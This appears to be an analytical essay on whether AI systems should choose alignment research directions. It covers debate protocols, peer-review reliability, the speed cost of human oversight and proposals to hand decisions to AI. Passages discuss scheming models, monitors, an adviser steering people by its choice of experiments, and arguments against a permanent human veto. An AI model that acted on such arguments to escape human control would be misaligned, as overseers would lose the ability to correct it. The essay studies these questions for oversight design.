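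When a model disagrees with the majority, its answer deserves attention but not automatic trust. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 15 random guesses would include the right answer about 99% of the time if each question had four options.

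Advisers should also give their rankings before they see each other's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that when copies of one model discussed a question, those in the minority tended to give in. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Discussion significantly improved accuracy only in panels of seven judges that mixed different models and personas. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) describes a system for choosing research problems in which AI agents rank anonymous candidates independently before they debate. The system then develops only the winner, whereas a group that wanted a portfolio would also keep the runners-up.

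### One choice in smaller pieces

Suppose a group has ten people who could build tools that read a model's internal activity or work on training that keeps a model's written reasoning faithful to what drives its answers. Asking which direction is better is likely to get a vague answer, so the group splits the choice into smaller questions.

| Smaller question | How people could answer it | Room for disagreement |
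|---|---|---|
| How much misbehaviour can monitors catch today from written reasoning alone? | Test current models | Small |
| Will written reasoning still be informative in two years? | Extend the trend across recent models | Moderate |
| Will tools that work on current models work on later ones? | Look at how earlier tools carried over | Large |
| Will other groups build the tools anyway? | Ask them | Moderate |
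| Which would be worse to miss, hidden reasoning or misleading written reasoning? | Argue about it | Large |

The group might have a different AI system argue for each direction and let a human judge decide. Ideally, each system will look for the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge has to examine only that point.

In a debate between two AI systems, Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and Bob chooses one of them to challenge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is enough to expose a false claim. Suppose Alice argues for the internal tools on the grounds that most published tests support them, and she counts two thirds in favour. If at most half actually support the tools, at least a quarter of the tests she counts in favour don't belong there. Each time Bob checks one of these at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding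 one that was wrongly counted, and ten picks give him at least a 94% chance.

If Alice instead says that 50 tests out of 99 support the tools, a single mistake would reverse her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the protocol, Bob can object that her case is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because nobody should rely on a fragile argument when every step involves fuzzy human judgment.

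This rule could be awkward for research agendas. The choice between the internal tools and the training may depend almost entirely on whether written reasoning stays informative. If so, any honest case for either direction is fragile. The debate would have no winner, but it would reveal the assumption that matters most. The group could then hedge by putting some people on each direction.

The number of debates needed also rises if the judge can't settle Bob's challenge directly and Alice has to split her claim again. With three such levels, Bob's chance of exposing a false case could be as low as 1 in 64 per debate. The group might need about 190 debates, each ending in one human judgment, to have a 95% chance of exposing it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only for verdicts can do fundamentally better on such problems.

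### When the pieces need judgment too

The proof assumes that the judge answers the lowest-level questions correctly. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails in alignment research, because experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions. Their example is how relevant an experiment on one specially built model is to whether a different model is scheming. If the judge gets that wrong, every conclusion that relies on the experiment may be wrong too. They think splitting a question still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but whether that holds for alignment research is an open question.

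The evidence on human judges is mildly encouraging. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a single AI system arguing for one answer. But the debate group began below 50%, so random changes of mind would also have raised its score, and it finished not far above chance.

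Judges' confidence was informative, though. In a larger pool of participants, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time. A research group could act on a verdict when judges are confident in it and spread its bets when they are not.

Presentation can also sway judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) that tricks such as jargon and extra length moved people's verdicts on detective stories by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. They had kept only debates in which the tricks swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

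None of these people were judging research directions. The closest experiment, *Debate as Reward* (2026), used AI judges to decide which research ideas to reward. Without an agent that first broke each idea into its methodological parts, the judges accepted too many proposals that only superficially resembled good ones. That supports splitting the judgment up. The version the study adopted accepted no ideas wrongly, but it accepted only 30% of the ideas it should have. Such a judge would be useful for finding a few good directions, but a group that dropped every idea the judge rejected would lose most of its good ones.

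### Putting the answers back together

Even if people answered every smaller question well, the group would still have to combine the answers. Suppose its judges conclude that there is a 70% chance that written reasoning will stop being informative, a 60% chance that the internal tools will work on later models, and a 50% chance that nobody else will build them. Suppose also that the case for assigning ten people needs all three. Multiplying gives 21%, but that is right only if the three are independent. Depending on how they are related, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Here 21% is probably too high, because other groups are more likely to build the tools if written reasoning stops being informative.

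The group can avoid this mistake by asking each question assuming the earlier answers were favourable. This works for a short chain of requirements but is much harder when a case rests on a body of evidence, because fully describing ten yes-or-no findings that might depend on each other in any way takes 1,023 separate probabilities.

Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, don't satisfactorily handle dependencies between pieces of evidence. They give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If each paper alone would double the odds, ten independent papers would multiply them by 1,024. If the papers only repeat what follows from the shared theory, all ten together might little more than double the odds. The same problem would arise if ten papers favoured one research direction and relied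 on the same theory. Some dependencies appear only among three or more papers, so comparing papers in pairs can miss them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping dependencies with networks that safety engineers already use, and testing whether AI systems can forecast sets of correlated events.

They also propose reducing the amount of evidence people have to combine. An AI agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new results that preserve as much as possible of what the research had taught. Developers would score the condensed version by how well a separate agent could use it alone to predict the conclusions of the original research. A group considering the internal tools might then read and repeat three experiments instead of weighing 200 papers. Asking an agent to select the three most important papers would be easier, but the group would have to trust its selection.

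The proposal is untested. The score would also reward faithfulness to the original research, including its mistakes. If all 200 papers relied on the same false assumption, a good condensed version would lead the second agent to the same false conclusions. People would be more likely to notice the assumption in three experiments than in 200 papers, especially if they repeated the experiments on a different kind of model. But a condensed version can't include results from directions nobody tried, so a group would still need some other reason to fund those.

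## What is lost if humans keep these decisions

A research group that finds AI advice on research directions too hard to trust could leave the choice to people. It still couldn't check the choice in advance, because most of the same doubts apply to people's judgment. The group would also lose some speed, and its research would suffer if an AI system would have chosen better.

### The cost in time

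Suppose people spend a share h of research time setting direction, and AI systems speed up everything else by a factor of s. If the people and the AI systems have to wait for each other, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If humans keep deciding which alignment research to pursue, the time they take limits how much AI can speed up the research overall, as Amdahl's law describes. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. Greenblatt suggests in his essay for Redwood Research that AI systems as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people.

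| Speed-up of everything else | Overall, if people set direction for 10% of the time | Overall, if they do so for 5% | Overall, if AI systems do it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 12.2 | 30 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 100 |

When AI systems only double the speed of the other work, keeping people in charge of these decisions slows research very little. When they make the other work 30 times faster, keeping people in charge gives up between 60% and 75% of the possible speed. If these decisions took up 10% of a programme that once lasted 100 weeks, the programme would now take 13 weeks, and the agents would spend ten of those waiting for people.

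People could decide while experiments were running, but their part would still take ten weeks. Deciding twice as fast would help more, cutting the total to eight weeks. The easiest way to do that is to read an AI system's summary instead of the research, which gives the system more influence over the decision.

The group could also decide less often. Suppose it holds a week-long review every quarter. At 30 times human speed, agents would finish a quarter's research in three days and then wait a week for the group to complete its review. If the group reviewed their work once a month instead, the agents would do about two and a half years of research between reviews, and all of it could go in the wrong direction.

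The formula may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that extra experiments can't make up for less careful planning. Kwa examined a similar assumption about code, giving a personal view that others at METR dispute. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If coding had taken half of their time and had to stay in step with their other work, code output could at most have doubled. Kwa therefore favours models in which extra code partly substitutes for other work. He estimates that coding agents alone made researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some of the extra code may be padding.

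If setting direction takes 10% of research time and people keep doing it, the simplest model of this kind predicts that a 30-fold speed-up would fall to about 21-fold, rather than to 7.7-fold. The smaller loss is plausible where experiments are quick and need little compute, because a group can try many ideas instead of thinking hard about which to try. It is less plausible for long training runs.

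### When delay is dangerous

Suppose a developer needs 60 weeks' worth of safety research, at human speed, before it can safely build its next system. AI systems working alone at 30 times human speed would finish in two weeks. If people kept the job of setting direction, and that made up 10% of the work, the research would take almost eight weeks. The delay would hardly matter if the nearest rival were a year behind, but a less careful rival only four weeks behind could overtake the developer.

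The delay may also affect safety research more than other AI research. Greenblatt expects that work on making AI systems safe to rely on will benefit more from extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, than capabilities work will. Suppose AI speeds up capabilities research only 5 times, because it has to wait for large training runs, and safety research 30 times. If setting direction made up 10% of the original working time in both, and people keep doing it at human speed, capabilities research slows from 5 times human speed to 3.6, and safety research from 30 to 7.7. A developer that required human approval for everything out of caution would then slow its safety work more than its capabilities work.

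Delay reduces risk when it applies mainly to the dangerous steps, such as building or releasing a more capable system, or when rivals slow down too. It also gives people time to learn from events. The incidents of 2026 changed research priorities because something went wrong with models already in use. If agents did five years of research in two months, few new incidents would occur in that time to show that they were pursuing the wrong research.

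### How well people choose research

Much of the best evidence on how well people choose research comes from organisations that fund it, because they keep the scores that reviewers give to proposals. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review, it was only 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviews helps:

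reliability of n reviews = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single review. The funders averaged three to five reviewers per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers.

Choosing different reviewers might not help much. Reviewers the funders had picked for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than others did, and only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers.

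In a better-known study, a team led by Elizabeth Pier found no agreement between different reviewers of the same grant application. The team simulated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, with 43 reviewers scoring 25 real applications. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), each reviewer consistently turned an application's weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers did this in different ways.

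Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 between individual reviewers before discussion. After panel discussion, alpha was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, so each panel had reached a consensus that the other panels didn't share. The safety researchers in TASTE likewise agreed no more with the other pair after discussion than before.

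Erosheva, Martinková and Lee object in *When zero may not be zero* (2021) that the NIH had funded all 25 applications. Reviewers who are good at telling strong proposals from weak ones can still appear to disagree completely when all the proposals are strong. Pier's team also had only 83 ratings, so the true reliability could have been as high as 0.14. Erosheva and colleagues found reliability above 0.6 for complete sets of applications to two American organisations.

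That sounds much better than the Norwegian figures, but it seems to describe the average of about three reviews. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, by the same team, estimates the reliability of a single review at one of the two organisations as 0.37. By the formula above, the average of three such reviews has a reliability of 0.64, which is within the Norwegian range.

Reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones to some extent, but they have trouble choosing among good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund poorer applications 81% to 82% of the time, but only 33% to 35% of the time for top-scoring ones. A research group choosing between two serious directions faces the harder task of choosing among good options.

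Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, so other studies have compared scores with later results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants. On average, grants that scored one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer high-impact papers. The analysis controlled for applicants' publication records and institutions, so reviewers probably weren't just rewarding well-known names.

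Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now seldom funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

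The two analyses are compatible. Grants with scores in the best 2% produced more citations, but scores between 3% and 20% were almost uninformative, partly because the range is so narrow. Fang and colleagues' result amounts to a correlation of about 0.09 within the best fifth. If scores and results were normally distributed, that would correspond to roughly 0.19 across all applications, which is still low. Both analyses include only funded grants, so they can't show how many good projects the reviewers rejected.

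Citations are a crude measure of research quality, and leaders who know their own team may choose better than reviewers judging strangers' proposals. But in Wen, Si and colleagues' forecasting study, the majority view of AI researchers picked the better idea in only about half of the pairs, so there is little reason to expect leaders' judgment to be much better.

AI advice only has to be better than human judgment, which seems to be a low standard, but it could still be hard to show that an adviser exceeds it. If people choose correctly 54% of the time and an adviser does so 60% of the time, demonstrating the difference would take about 420 independent decisions, by the same method as the earlier calculations. Much of the disagreement between reviewers is noise, which a model trained on thousands of their judgments could partly average out. The model might then be as consistent as a large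 panel at little cost, but it would also learn any bias the reviewers shared.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of applications and funders could choose among these by lottery or according to their own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its programmes. A research group could similarly use an AI adviser to screen out weak proposals and let people choose among the rest.

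### What people would keep

Some choices of research direction depend on values as well as predictions. Two people might agree on how likely one project is to stop terrorists from misusing AI and how likely another is to stop AI systems from escaping human control, but disagree about which outcome matters more. An adviser that supplies only a ranking makes this judgment for them, perhaps without anyone noticing. People can avoid this by asking for a separate forecast for each project and weighing the forecasts themselves. Greenblatt wants people to keep the largest choices about values, such as how Earth should be governed in the long run, even after they have handed over nearly everything else.

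People can also be held responsible. A research leader who makes a bad decision can explain it and may lose her job over it, whereas a developer will probably have retired an AI adviser before the results of its advice arrive. But if the leader couldn't evaluate what she approved, holding her responsible doesn't make the decision any better.

Human judgment can be useful even when it is worse than an AI system's, because people make different mistakes. Suppose an AI adviser picks the better of two directions 75% of the time, a research leader does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 82% of the time. They disagree on 45% of decisions, and then the adviser is right two times out of three. If the leader always overruled the adviser, the final choice would be right only 60% of the time. It would be better to study a decision further when they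 disagree. The leader would have to form her view before reading the advice, or her errors would no longer be independent.

People also need enough expertise to notice mistakes, and they may lose it if they stop doing research. Anthropic quotes one employee who hadn't written any code for about five months. It also quotes a remark about days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only anecdotes, but a leader who hasn't run an experiment for three years could easily miss a flaw in a pilot. A group could have its staff choose and carry out some projects without AI help, accepting that these would be slower.

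### Whether people are really choosing

People can make the final decision and still have little control over it. Suppose agents identify 20 possible directions, shortlist three and write a page about each. The research leader picks one. She has rejected two directions and the agents have rejected 17, and most of what she knows about the three comes from the agents.

She may also accept the agents' output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people under pressure to review large amounts of AI-written research quickly will miss more mistakes, citing a 2012 review of research on this bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. The review appeared in a medical informatics journal, so its findings may not transfer exactly to research leaders. But research leaders would be under similar time pressure, and they would seldom find out later that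 they had accepted bad advice. Questioning the AI system may not be enough to prevent this. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who questioned a single AI system arguing for one answer became no more accurate.

Anthropic has already faced this pressure with code. Its agents write so much that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. The company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic could measure this benefit because it already knew which bugs had caused incidents. A research group has no similar record of its past mistakes in choosing research directions.

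Bowkis and colleagues sketch a later stage of automation in which people act like a funding body and read safety assessments that increasingly use unfamiliar concepts. The evidence on grant review suggests that this would be hard even with ordinary proposals. An actual funding body can consult scientists who had no part in a proposal, but if copies of one model write the proposals, run the experiments and summarise the results, the people deciding have no comparable source of independent advice.

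Bowkis and colleagues suggest some ways to help human reviewers. Agents could be required to point out the most important decisions they made. Reviewers could also use the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures not to be enough on their own, because human judgment is limited however well people organise it.

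A group can at least test how carefully its leaders review advice. A high approval rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is reading it. To find out which, the group could mix some deliberately flawed recommendations in with the real ones. A leader who misses half of these flaws has only a 3% chance of catching five out of five.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI help. In both tests, the planted errors may be easier to spot than an adviser's real errors.

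The group can also check the directions that the agents rejected. Suppose three of the 17 rejected directions are better than anything on the shortlist. If the leader picks two rejected directions at random and studies them, she has a 33% chance of finding at least one of the three. Over four rounds with similar lists, the chance rises to 80%. This only works if she can recognise a better direction, and it can't reveal directions that the agents never listed.

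### Keeping control, handing it over or slowing down

Greenblatt would have humans make strategic decisions only until AI systems could reliably improve their own alignment and judgment. He would then move to full deference, because human thinking could quickly become too slow to compete, though the AI systems could still ask people for advice. He also writes that hurried deference poses "huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be much better. His case for handing over therefore rests largely on time pressure, and is weaker for a developer that can wait.

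*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, goes further and argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions of every kind. It says AI systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and much faster. People would first need strong evidence that the systems weren't scheming, and the systems would have to do well at lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. People would also make decisions in consultation with AI for a period. If the handover came early, the law should ideally let people take control back.

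Bentham's Bulldog rejects the objection that handing decisions to AI would deprive people of their say, since voters already delegate most decisions to elected representatives. Bentham's Bulldog also opposes a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting a chess novice veto Magnus Carlsen's moves, and argues that people are most likely to reject the advice that would correct their worst errors, because they least want to make those changes. The same could happen in research if an adviser recommended closing the field in which a group's leaders had made their careers.

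The chess argument gets stronger as advisers improve. Suppose an adviser picks the better of two directions with probability p. A veto improves the average result only if people are more than p / (1 − p) times as likely to reject the adviser's wrong picks as its right ones. That ratio is 2.3 for an adviser who is right 70% of the time and 9 for one who is right 90% of the time. Human reviewers' scores predict results only weakly, so few people could claim to be nine times as likely to reject a bad direction as a good one.

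But everyone can see that Carlsen wins his games, whereas no AI system has a comparable record of choosing research directions. A bad chess move can also lose only one game. Suppose one recommendation in a hundred would do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary good recommendation does good. A veto that stopped half of the harmful ones and 5% of the others would prevent about ten times as much harm as good. A veto can therefore be worthwhile for a few dangerous decisions even if using it routinely would make things worse.

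Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors in hard-to-supervise tasks no matter who does them, so they don't offer human control as a solution. They conclude that developers must train agents to do these tasks reliably before depending on those agents. People acting as a funding body couldn't be relied on to catch the mistakes of agents that lacked this training.

Slowing AI development would relieve the time pressure and let people keep making these decisions for longer. In the earlier example, research led by people took almost eight weeks while a rival was four weeks behind. If the rival paused for four weeks, the developer could finish the research without handing the choice of direction to AI. Anthropic says it would be good to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development so that alignment research and society could keep up. It expects it would slow or pause if other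 leading developers verifiably did the same.

Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less than a wider one, because it would mainly change who was in the lead. A wider pause would need developers in several countries to agree on what should trigger and end it, and who should judge. They would also have to verify that the others had stopped, which is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic has a commercial interest in not stopping alone, but less cautious rivals are a real problem regardless.

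A slowdown would give people more time to notice and correct their mistakes, though it wouldn't make them better at choosing research. It would work best if researchers could keep studying the most capable existing models, since they can't test some ideas on weaker ones. Greenblatt says he might be happy with a pause of several decades in which people did the alignment research, but he thinks such a pause would be harder to achieve than deference to AI systems.

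### Dividing the decisions

A group can keep some of these decisions and hand over the rest. Greenblatt expects people to defer to AI systems on some tasks well before they defer on everything. For a research agenda, the group could divide the decisions by level.

| Decision | Who decides | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Next step or next experiment | AI systems | Read a random sample of the logs |
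| Project within an agreed direction and budget | AI systems, unless someone objects within a set time | Examine projects that are costly or hard to undo |
| Research direction | People, after writing down their own ranking | Study the cases where they and the adviser disagree |
| Division of resources, and any cut to the oversight of AI systems | People | Ask AI systems for evidence and counterarguments |

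Handing over only the project decisions to AI systems could recover much of the lost speed. Suppose people's 10% of the time is 6% on projects and 4% on directions and resources. If AI systems made the project decisions 30 times faster, the overall speed-up would rise from 7.7 to 13.9.

Agents could also start work on a project while people considered whether to veto it. If someone objected after a week, the group would have wasted a week of computing, but it wouldn't have held up the projects that nobody objected to. This is reasonable for work that people can easily stop, but it is a poor way to decide whether to close a research direction, because silence counts as approval and a busy leader may never look. For those decisions, the group could require someone to write down why they agree before it acts.

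Decisions about experiments also affect decisions about research directions, because an adviser that chooses every experiment controls most of the evidence people will use to judge a direction. If it gave one direction easy tests and another difficult ones, people could make every high-level decision themselves and still end up with the adviser's choice. To guard against this, people could design a few of the most important experiments themselves and settle on the tests before any results came in.
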